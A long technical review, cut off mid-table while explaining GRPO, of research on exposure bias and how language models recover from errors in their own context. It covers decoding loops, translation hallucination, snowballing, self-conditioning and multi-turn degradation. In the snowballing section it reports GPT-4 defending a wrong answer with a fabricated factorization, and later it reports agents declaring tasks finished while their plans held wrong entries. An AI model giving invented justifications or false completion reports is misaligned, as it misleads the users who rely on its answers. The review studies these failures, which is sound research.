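The consistency gap, about 3%, was larger than the quality gap, about 1%, but a muddled prefix is harder for any writer or model to continue consistently. Neither gap clearly grew with length.

He et al. scored the new tokens against 10,000 real passages instead of the one true continuation, because a real prefix can make that continuation easier to guess. Suppose somebody asks what you did yesterday and the reference answer is "I watched a movie". A model that is given "I watched" can easily guess the rest. If the model starts from scratch and writes "I went to school", its answer is just as good but scores badly against the reference. The teacher-forced translation model of Korakakis and Vlachos scored 1.9 BLEU higher after true prefixes than after its own, and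 this effect may account for some of the difference.

### Recovery from a damaged prefix

He and colleagues next damaged the prefix, by shuffling it or by replacing 30% of its tokens with random ones, and let the model write for a while before scoring it. The gap to undamaged text shrank steadily as the model wrote, on both EB-M and EB-C, whereas compounding errors would be expected to widen it. They called this shrinking self-recovery and suggested that it counteracts the harm from the model's own mistakes.

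One prefix was a scrambled article about an Australian air force officer named Headlam. The model continued it with a grammatical passage in which another officer "replaced Headlam in October 1942". Even after 120 random words, its text had some of the structure of English. He and colleagues got similar results in a small translation test, where they forced a German–English model to begin with three random words. The model produced "still take open action as the judge saw me", and the second half correctly translates the German.

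Recovery in these tests means only that the text looks normal again. The model need not have noticed an error or corrected a false statement, and it may have invented the officer who replaced Headlam. He et al. acknowledge that a model that ignored its prefix would easily pass their test.

They also use a model built to have a lot of exposure bias to give a reason to expect little harm from teacher forcing. The data contains AA, AB, BA and BB equally often. The model starts with A 90% of the time and, after an A, gives another A a probability of 90% instead of the correct 50%. After a B, its prediction is correct. The total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, is 0.4 after A and 0 after B. It averages 0.2 over real prefixes and 0.36 over the model's own, so EB-C is 1.8.

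A model gets into this state only if the prefix it writes most often is also the one after which it predicts worst. Teacher forcing tends to have the opposite effect, because the model both learns well from prefixes that are common in the training text and writes them often. This argument is convincing for common prefixes, but it applies less to rare ones that a model reaches only by mistake, which were the original worry.

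EB-C also gave a sensible result for ScratchGAN, which was trained adversarially and never used teacher forcing. Most of ScratchGAN's ratios were below 1, so it predicted better after its own text than after real text. It still wrote no better than a teacher-forced model, so removing exposure bias evidently doesn't guarantee better text.

### An error count that grows

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2022. They took their measure from the regret bounds of imitation learning, with an oracle $o$ as the expert. The loss at each step is the forward KL from the oracle's next-token probabilities to the model's, and the regret up to length $l$ adds up this loss on the prefixes the model writes:

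$$R_{\le l} = \sum_{t=1}^{l} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim d_\theta}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(o(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

Let $\epsilon_{\le l}$ be the average loss per step on the oracle's prefixes. Arora and colleagues then define the accumulated error and the percentage of excess error:

$$\text{AccErr}(l) = \frac{R_{\le l}}{\epsilon_{\le l}}, \qquad \%\text{ExAccErr}(l) = 100\left(\frac{R_{\le l}}{l\,\epsilon_{\le l}} - 1\right)$$

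If the model predicts equally well after both kinds of prefix, the accumulated error equals the length $l$ and the excess is zero.

Arora and colleagues tested the smallest GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter language model that OpenAI had trained on web pages. The oracle was a GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia. The tested model wrote completions of up to 512 tokens for 20,000 Wikipedia prompts of 50 tokens each. The researchers tried several decoding methods, which are rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. Top-k sampling draws from the $k$ most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

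| Decoding method | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token (greedy) | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search, 5 candidates | 70% | 0.81 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |
| Top-k, $k = 100$ | 35% | 0.17 |
| Nucleus, $p = 0.94$ | 49% | 0.22 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 |

The excess grew almost in proportion to length, so Arora and colleagues describe the accumulated error as growing "near-quadratically". The measured error was still far below the worst case of the $T^2\epsilon$ bound. Over 500 tokens, that worst case would be 500 times the error of a model with no accumulation. The measured excess of 61% makes it 1.61 times, so the curve of accumulated error bends upward only slightly.

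Arora and colleagues also argue that perplexity cannot reveal this kind of damage. In their data, log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error on real prefixes, but only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own prefixes. Perplexity is calculated from a model's predictions after real text, so a low perplexity doesn't show that the model predicts well after text it generated itself.

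### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' measures are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Dividing the regret by $l\epsilon_{\le l}$ gives much the same ratio as EB-C, but over a whole text instead of at one position. For plain sampling, this ratio is 1.39 in one study and at most 1.03 in the other.

Length explains part of the difference. If the 39% excess built up evenly over about 500 tokens, it would be around 8% over the first 100. He and colleagues stopped at 100 tokens and found a smaller excess than that.

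The choice of distance probably explains some of the remaining difference. If the oracle gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the model gives it 0.001, that word adds about 3.1 to the forward KL. If the model's probability falls to one in a million, the word adds about 6.6, while the total variation distance, which can never exceed 1, hardly changes. A few prefixes after which the model gives a sensible word almost no probability can therefore dominate Arora and colleagues' average but barely affect EB-C.

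The models' training data also differed in how closely it matched their judges. He and colleagues' small model was trained on text generated by the model that later judged it, whereas GPT-2 was trained on web pages and judged by a model adapted to Wikipedia. A real Wikipedia prefix keeps GPT-2's predictions close to encyclopedia style, but as GPT-2 writes on, its text can drift back toward the style of web pages, and the judge's probabilities may then differ more and more from GPT-2's. That drift would raise the excess error even though GPT-2 was continuing the kind of text it had trained on. Exposure bias in the strict sense concerns prefixes unlike the training text, so this set-up cannot separate it from the effect of the drift.

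The choice of decoding method also complicates these results. He and colleagues mostly used plain sampling, and top-k sampling gave them similar results. Arora and colleagues' largest figures come from greedy decoding and beam search, which would produce unusual text even from an exact model. Their ranking of decoding methods by excess error is also hard to interpret as a ranking by exposure bias. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 makes unlikely tokens more common, which should produce stranger prefixes, yet it has the lowest excess error. Methods that produce more repetition have higher excess error, except that greedy decoding and beam search are in the opposite order, so repetition may be raising the measured error rather than resulting from exposure bias.

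He and colleagues have the better test of whether exposure bias does harm, because their model and its evaluator shared a training distribution. However, their texts are too short to rule out the growth with length that Arora and colleagues saw at 500 tokens. Neither study compared both text lengths using the same model and distance measure, which could have resolved the disagreement.

### When the input comes from another domain

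In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained a transformer to translate German medical texts into English, then tested it on software manuals, laws, the Koran and film subtitles. On these unfamiliar texts, the model often hallucinated, writing fairly fluent English unrelated to the German. It translated the subtitle "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it", and a Koran verse about those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", a warning typical of medicine leaflets.

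Wang and Sennrich compared a model trained with teacher forcing to one that they then fine-tuned with minimum risk training, which scores complete translations that the model generates. They ran the comparison with and without label smoothing, a regularizer that assigns a little probability to tokens other than the correct one.

| Training | BLEU, medical | BLEU, other domains | Hallucinations, other domains |
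|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 58.3 | 9.7 | 35% |
| … then minimum risk training | 58.4 | 10.2 | 29% |
| Teacher forcing with label smoothing | 58.9 | 11.2 | 33% |
| … then minimum risk training | 58.8 | 12.0 | 26% |

On medical text, the teacher-forced models hallucinated only 1% to 2% of the time, and minimum risk training made no real difference to BLEU. A developer who tested only on medical text would have concluded that exposure bias didn't matter. In the other domains, minimum risk training removed only about a fifth of the hallucinations. Some of that reduction may come from training directly for a translation score rather than from training on the model's own prefixes.

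A second experiment by Wang and Sennrich gives more direct evidence about the prefix. They measured the probability that the model gave to each token of the correct translation and of a distractor, a random medical sentence of the same length. At the first few tokens, the model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability. After that, it gave the two about equal probability, although the distractor had no connection with the German sentence. Once a translation had started wrongly, the source text no longer steered the model back to the correct one. Minimum risk training widened the gap in probability between the correct translation and the distractor at the later tokens.

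This also explains why a more thorough search made the translations worse. Beam search with 50 candidates can retain a hallucination despite its unlikely first tokens, and the hallucination's later tokens then score as well as those of a correct translation. With label smoothing, increasing the number of candidates from one to 50 raised the share of hallucinations from 27% to 39% after teacher forcing, and from 24% to 32% after minimum risk training.

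On medical text, the model relied on its prefix in much the same way, but it gave the right opening a much higher probability and so rarely had an error to recover from. The harm from exposure bias depends on how often a model makes errors and how well it continues after them, and a change of domain can make errors much more frequent. He et al. tested their model on the kind of text it was trained on, which may be one reason they found so little harm.

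### Loops

With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, GPT-2 soon starts to repeat itself. Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, asked whether exposure bias causes this. In their experiments, about 93% of greedy outputs ended in a loop, compared with fewer than 1% with any form of sampling.

They reasoned that if exposure bias causes a loop, then before the loop starts the model must make mistakes that lead it into states that did not occur in training. To check for mistakes, they compared 50 generated passages, cut off before the loop, with the real passages that followed the same prompts, and could tell which was which 78% of the time. To check the states, they counted how many hidden states from real text lay close to GPT-2's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes for each token. This count dropped rapidly as the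 text went on under greedy decoding, but under sampling it stayed only slightly below the count for real text.

Both conditions held, and Chiang and Chen concluded that exposure bias is probably a partial cause. But they claim only that the conditions are necessary, so meeting them doesn't prove that exposure bias is a cause. Dull text is easy to recognize even when it contains nothing that later sentences would have to recover from, and a repetitive passage will have unusual hidden states whatever started the repetition.

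Their experiment on how loops sustain themselves is more informative. They took five sentences from a web article, added another sentence one to three times, and measured how closely GPT-2's continuation matched that sentence on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Times the sentence appears | Sentence from one of GPT-2's loops | Opening sentence of a real article |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
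| 3 | 0.89 | 0.49 |

Each repetition of a sentence makes the next more likely, even when a person wrote the sentence. This is the clearest case in these studies of the feedback that the growth claim describes. It may not be a prediction error, though, because a sentence that has just appeared three times in a row in human text may well belong to a chant or a song, and predicting it a fourth time could be reasonable.

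In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found the same feedback earlier and traced the loops to the decoding method. They had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) continue 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens each. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with at least three consecutive copies of the same phrase.

| Source of the text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity under GPT-2 |
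|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Nucleus sampling, $p = 0.95$ | 0.36% | 13.1 |

Greedy decoding and beam search produce text that is far more predictable than what people write. People avoid stating the obvious, so they regularly use less likely words, which a search for the most probable text leaves out. This can happen even when the model has no fault. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, though a real sequence almost never looks like that. Greedy decoding from a perfect model of the coin would therefore produce only heads.

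The same GPT-2 almost never loops under sampling, so the decoding method must be the main cause of its loops. Arora and colleagues attribute the repetition to accumulated errors, partly because the per-step error on real text is the same for every decoding method. This shows that the repetition arises during generation, but it fits Holtzman and colleagues' explanation equally well.

Plain sampling has a different fault, for which exposure bias is a more plausible explanation. GPT-2 gives slightly too much probability to tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens. Each is unlikely, but together they come up often enough to spoil a long text. Holtzman and colleagues describe the model as "confusing itself" with the resulting contexts, and cite a perplexity of 22.7 for its samples, compared with 12.4 for human text. However, a model that always spread its probabilities too widely would show a similar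 gap even if it predicted no worse after its own text, so the figure mixes the two effects.

Nucleus sampling cuts off the unsuitable tokens and lowers the perplexity to 13.1. It also scored best on a test that combined human judgments with the model's probabilities to measure both quality and diversity. It does this without new training, by keeping odd tokens out of the prefix. Much of the bad text that people blamed on teacher forcing in 2019 could therefore be fixed with a better sampling method.

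### A step that the model never learned

Better sampling cannot help a model that has not learned the right prediction, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task. The model receives a graph's connections in random order, then the start and the goal, and must write the path between them.

For example, the list might be 31→8, 5→12, 12→40, 5→31, with start 5 and goal 8. The answer is 5, 31, 8, which is easy to find by working backward because only 31 leads to 8. But after the true prefix 5, 31, the model only needs to find the entry that begins with 31 and copy the other number. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer.

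Because of the cheat, the model can learn how to plan only from the first step of the path, which is a poor source of information. To get that step right, the model must trace the whole path backward. A single error in this procedure makes the answer essentially arbitrary, so training does not reward a procedure that is nearly right. If the procedure had five steps, with ten candidate operations for each, only one combination in 100,000 would be right.

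Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, the pre-trained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a model with a different design, on up to 200,000 such graphs. All three fit the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. To confirm the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random neighbor of the start as the first step. In nearly all settings, the models followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

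Two changes to training support the Clever Hans explanation. When the models wrote the path in reverse, from goal to start, every step became a simple lookup, and even the models without pre-training solved the task. The second change replaced the correct answer in the prefix with a row of identical placeholder tokens, so the models had nothing to copy. Most models then could not learn even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs they learned to solve new problems. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) treats the explanation as a hypothesis and notes that the second change did not work consistently.

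Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories. A novel may present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory. A model that is always given the conflict and backstory can learn to deduce the resolution without learning to plan a backstory that makes it possible. It would then write arbitrary conflicts with contrived endings. They have not tested this, and it would be hard to test.

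*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) connects this failure with exposure bias. In its account, teacher forcing leaves an early token unlearned, so the model gets it wrong when it writes, and a cascade of errors follows. In the path task, though, the errors don't cascade, because the later steps follow correctly from the wrong first one. A program that checks the answer and lets the model try again can help a model that has learned the plan but makes mistakes while writing it, but in this task it could only give the model another guess.

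A careless prefix-swapping test would still show very large exposure bias. With five paths, the model would finish almost every problem correctly after a true prefix that included the first step, but about one in five after a prefix it generated itself. The true prefix helps because it supplies the first step, which is the only one the model cannot predict.

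## Do large language models recover from errors already in their context?

The small model in He and colleagues' study recovered from scrambled prefixes in the sense that its text soon looked normal again. A chat model is also expected to reach the right answer. This usually requires it to notice the error and then produce a better answer, and a model can do either without the other. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides the process further, into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it.

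### Defending a wrong first word

In an early study, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The questions were about whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. Most of these take several steps to work out, but the models began their answers with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT got 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 got 17%.

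When the models gave a wrong answer, they always justified it. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave the false justification that 13 × 745 = 9,677. In a separate session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false justifications when shown them in isolation, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Zhang and colleagues used the term snowballing for cases where one mistake leads a model to make others that it would not otherwise make.

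The questions made snowballing hard to avoid. All the numbers in the prime questions were prime, so after answering "No" a model could only invent a factorization or take back its answer. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning first, none of the answers about senators were wrong, and at most 10% of those about primes and 30% of those about flights were. But when GPT-4 did make an error, it still snowballed about 95% of the time.

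### A running total with mistakes in it

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured the effect of many past errors with a simple task. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns an integer from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

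| Turn | Word | Number | Correct total | Total after a slip at turn 2 | Counts as correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 | Yes |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 67 | No |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | cable | −32 | −39 | −29 | Yes |

A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model with a constant error rate would therefore have the same accuracy on every turn, but accuracy fell as the task went on. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was almost perfect on the first turn, yet within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes.

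A model's accuracy could drop over many turns because the context grows longer or because it contains mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. Accuracy dropped by turn 100 even when every earlier reply was correct, so length must have caused that drop. It dropped further as the share of wrong replies rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning and compare it to exposure bias, which concerns single tokens.

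Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. With a correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still almost perfect at turn 100. But their accuracy also fell as the share of errors in the history rose, so size did not prevent self-conditioning.

Qwen3 models that reason before each reply were about equally accurate at turn 100 regardless of how many earlier totals were wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made these models aim for a correct result rather than a likely continuation. The reasoning from earlier turns is also deleted from the history, and the new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. The result shows that old errors stopped causing new ones, but it does not show that the models corrected the old errors, because the scoring gives no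 credit for fixing a wrong total.

Other remedies had mixed results. Gemma 3 models prompted to reason step by step still self-conditioned. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals helped some of them at first, but the checks used up the context window and sometimes introduced new errors. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked well because it removes most of the errors from the context. This is only possible when a task doesn't depend on older turns.

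Models seem weakest at keeping a running total from turn to turn. When Sinha and colleagues tested the skills separately, models looked up numbers and added pairs almost perfectly. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes and found that inserted blocks of text damaged a running counter far more than the work within each step. *LEAD* (2026) reports that isolating the steps of a long puzzle from each other matters more than shortening the context.

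### More mistakes can be the right prediction

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning follows from the goal of pre-training, which is to predict the most likely next token. In human text, mistakes come in clusters because some writers are more careless than others. Imagine a collection of worked sums in which careful people wrote 90% of the pages and got 1% of their lines wrong, while careless people wrote the rest and got 30% wrong. If $q$ is the probability that a careless person wrote the page, given the lines so far, the correct prediction for the next line is

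$$P(\text{error}) = 0.01\,(1-q) + 0.30\,q$$

| Errors in the first ten lines | Probability of a careless writer ($q$) | Chance that the next line is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 13% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 86% | 26% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 30% |

After seeing two errors in ten lines, a perfect model of these pages would make mistakes in about a quarter of its next lines, even if it could do every sum. It would have no exposure bias, because its predicted probabilities would be exactly right after every prefix. But the user wants a correct sum, not a likely one. The same sensitivity to context lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at this, which may be why size did not help against self-conditioning.

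However, correct prediction explains only part of what Sinha and colleagues saw. If the perfect model wrote whole pages by itself, some pages would have more errors than others, but the average error rate would be 3.9% on every line, the same as in the data. A real model also sometimes slips by getting the sum wrong. Each slip then counts as evidence of a careless writer and makes deliberate-looking mistakes more likely, so the average can rise with length.

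Human text also contains corrections. Authors usually fix their own mistakes before anyone reads the text, but a reader who spots a mistake may reply to point it out. A good predictor of such text should therefore expect a correction more often when the error is in someone else's message than when it is in the writer's own.

### The same error in the user's message

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. For example, the user asks for 1 + 1, and "The answer is 3" appears in one of the two places. Tsui defines the blind spot as

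$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in user messages but only 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop in its recovery rate. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without built-in reasoning and was 41% for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025. The models could clearly correct many of these errors but did so less often in their own replies. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. Tsui found that the typical example in five common supervised fine-tuning datasets contains no such word, and that fine-tuning on corrections also reduced the blind spot.

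These errors were planted, and many were obvious. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into a user's message. The models caught only 4% to 11% of them. Zhang and colleagues reported much higher rates, 67% and 87%, but they asked about one simple claim at a time and designed the questions so that false claims would be easy to check. Models probably miss most of their natural errors because they can't recognize them, wherever they appear. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* proposes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to correct.

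A model may also recover without mentioning the error. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) took wrong claims from the private reasoning of AI agents and presented them, word for word, as coming from an outside source. Models then openly rejected the claims more often. Even when they did not openly reject a claim, they often worked out the right answer silently, so counting only open corrections underestimates recovery.

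Planted text can also differ from a model's own text in how confidently the model predicts the next token while reading it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this confidence by how widely a model spreads its next-token probabilities. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model, made more confident predictions while reading its own answers than while reading four other models' answers to the same 20 prompts. The base model, which had only been through pre-training, showed no difference. In chat models, the difference was almost absent at 2 billion parameters and grew with size. Part of the explanation is an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was. When G. and Lindsey strengthened that signal, the predictions became less confident.

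Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found almost no correlation between how well models recognized inserted text as foreign and how often they resisted its direction. A planted error therefore tests how a model handles one particular kind of prefix, and the result may not apply to errors the model makes in ordinary use.

### Answering before the question is complete

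In conversation, models make errors that no one planted. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into small pieces. A second model simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers too early has to guess the missing facts, and its guess stays in the conversation.

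Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including code, mathematics and summaries, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Splitting an instruction might lose information, so as a control the models also received all the pieces together in a list. They then scored 95% as well as with the original wording, which rules out lost information as the main cause. Two further tests repeated what the user had already said. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

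| How the user gives the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list of pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then the full list at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The last row is the best test of recovery. By the end, the model has just received every piece again, as in the second row, but GPT-4o still scores 14 points lower than in the second row. The difference must come from the earlier conversation, which includes the model's own premature answers.

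Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times. The score in good runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models could still solve the tasks, but a bad start often led to a poor result. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others. They wrote longer replies, which tended to contain more assumptions. A reasoning model could ignore its old answers in the running-total task, but in these conversations it also has to use the earlier turns because they contain the user's requirements.

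Studies from 2026 still find that models do worse over several turns, but they disagree about the cause. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, report that even frontier models are affected, although further training nearly closed the gap in models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, saw accuracy fall in 17 models when they spread the answer choices of clinical questions over several turns. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the decline to models misunderstanding what the user wants rather than to a loss of ability. On that view, the user's incomplete messages cause much of the decline, and the model's earlier mistakes matter less.

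Deleting the model's replies while keeping the user's messages helps decide between these explanations. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) did this with mathematics problems split across several messages. Performance partly recovered, so the earlier replies caused some of the loss but not all of it.

Huang and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 write replies within 150 real ChatGPT conversations. A judge model found that something in an earlier reply had spoiled 14.3% of the 729 replies. In one example, a user asks for a different plotting method, and the new code keeps a setting that only made sense for the old one. When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, none of the 96 errors they retested came back. This rules out length as the cause, though some of the errors might also have disappeared on a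 second try with the original history.

### Recognizing a wrong draft

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 reasoning models with wrong solutions in the prompt. They chose problems that good open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and used the failed attempts as drafts. The instructions told the tested model to check each draft before writing its own solution. These are unweighted averages over hard problems from four mathematics competitions:

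| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76% | 62% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 lost two or three points, while most of the open models lost about 15 and GPT-OSS-20B lost two thirds of its correct answers. The set has only 60 problems, and Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of them, which may hide some of the harm. Still, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, then the strongest models, recovered from most of these drafts. Newer models have since overtaken both.

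Missing the errors only partly explains the open models' failures. Even when the prompt said the draft was wrong, their accuracy was usually well below what it was without a draft. Cheng and colleagues then looked only at responses in which the model itself had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In these responses, the Nemotron models did about as well as without a draft, or better. But on one competition, GPT-OSS-20B solved 34% of problems after rejecting the draft, compared with 59% without one. The two figures cover somewhat different problems, but counting only responses with a correct verdict should have raised the model's accuracy.

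In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, and a program can compare the structure of different solutions. When models were given a wrong draft, their new solutions were closer in structure to it than solutions written without a draft, even when the prompt had labeled the draft as wrong. This suggests how a rejected draft can still do harm. Ignoring all drafts would not be a good remedy, because correct drafts help. When Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh after finding an error, it did better with wrong drafts but worse with correct ones.

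### When the error has changed something outside the text

An agent that uses software tools often receives error messages, so it doesn't have to notice those errors unaided. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of agents in a survival game, found that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after long trial and error. They had more trouble when they forgot a step and received no message about it. Small models may not benefit even from a clear message. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small-model agents repeated a failed command word for word in 19% of cases after seeing it fail, compared with 0% before the attempt, mainly because the command was now in the context to copy.

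*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that agents had made in planning tasks, such as entering the wrong meal in a weekly plan. In 393 of the 1,074 practice runs that the agent declared finished, or more than a third, the plan still contained a wrong entry that the software had accepted without an error message.

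For the main experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues froze 319 runs after such a mistake and let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The wrong entry stayed in the plan, and only the history changed. The score is the share of the next two or three unfinished entries that were correct at the end:

| History given to the new agent | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| Original, with the mistake | 50% |
| Original, plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
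| Original, plus a note that identifies the mistake and gives the right value | 66% |
| Altered to show that the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

The truthful note helped, though partly because it supplied an answer that usually counted toward the score. The altered history contained the same answer but led to a worse result than leaving the mistake visible, possibly because the new agent treated the entry as done and moved on. Since no run started from a correct plan, the 50% does not measure how much harm the original mistake did.

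A second experiment varied both the history and the facts. After an agent had tried to change a database, Pakhomov and colleagues chose whether the change had really happened and whether the history reported success or failure. These are the shares of tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed:

| | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change happened | 49% | 38% |
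| The change did not happen | 28% | 45% |

The agents did better when the history was true, and they often failed to correct for a false one by checking the database. This limits the remedy that worked for running totals and conversations, which was to remove old errors from the context. Removal can help when an error exists only in the text, but if the error has also changed a file or a database, the agent needs to know about it to repair it.

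## Which stages of chat-model training already use the model's own text?

A chat model's early training stages use text written by people and other models, but the model itself writes much of the text for the later stages. OLMo 3, an open model family with many released intermediate versions, is typical. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) follows the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model through pre-training, mid-training (further pre-training on selected material, here including worked reasoning) and a third stage that completes the base model. The version that reasons before it answers then goes through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

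### Who writes the prefix at each stage

Other developers reorder, repeat or skip some of these stages. The user's prompt always comes from outside the model, so for every stage after pre-training, the second column refers only to the answer.

| Stage | Who writes the prefixes | What the model learns from | How dense the signal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Mostly people, partly other models | The next token of the text | Every token |
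| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | People or a stronger model | The next token of the example answer | Every token |
| Rejection sampling | The model, often an earlier version | The next token of its own answers that passed a check | Every token, accepted answers only |
| Preference training, stored answers | An earlier version or other models | Which of two answers is better | One comparison per pair |
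| Preference training, fresh answers | The current model | Which of two answers is better | One comparison per pair |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | The current model | The score of a reward model trained on people's preferences | One score per answer |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | The current model | Whether a program accepts the answer | One score per answer |

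*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) classes both kinds of reinforcement learning as on-policy, unlike SFT. In rejection sampling, which lies between the two, the model writes several answers to a problem, a check removes the bad ones, and SFT continues on the rest. The prefixes are the model's own, but they come from answers that passed the check, so a mistake stays in the data only if the model repaired it or the check missed it. The stored answers also go out of date, because each update changes the model but not the data.

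Reinforcement learning therefore trains a chat model on prefixes the model wrote itself. None of these stages provides a separate correct label for each token the model writes, but on-policy distillation does.

### How a reward at the end can teach a repair

A common algorithm for checkable rewards is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same problem, and a program gives each a reward $R_i$, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. As Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, every token of answer $i$ then receives the same advantage:

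$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

As in REINFORCE, a positive advantage makes those tokens more likely and a negative one less likely.

Suppose the problem asks how many pens there are in 6 boxes of 17, plus 5 loose pens. The correct answer is 107, but the model often gets the multiplication wrong. Its eight attempts might look like this:

| Attempts | First step | What follows | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
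|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 × 6 = 102 | Adds 5 | 107 | 1 | +1 |
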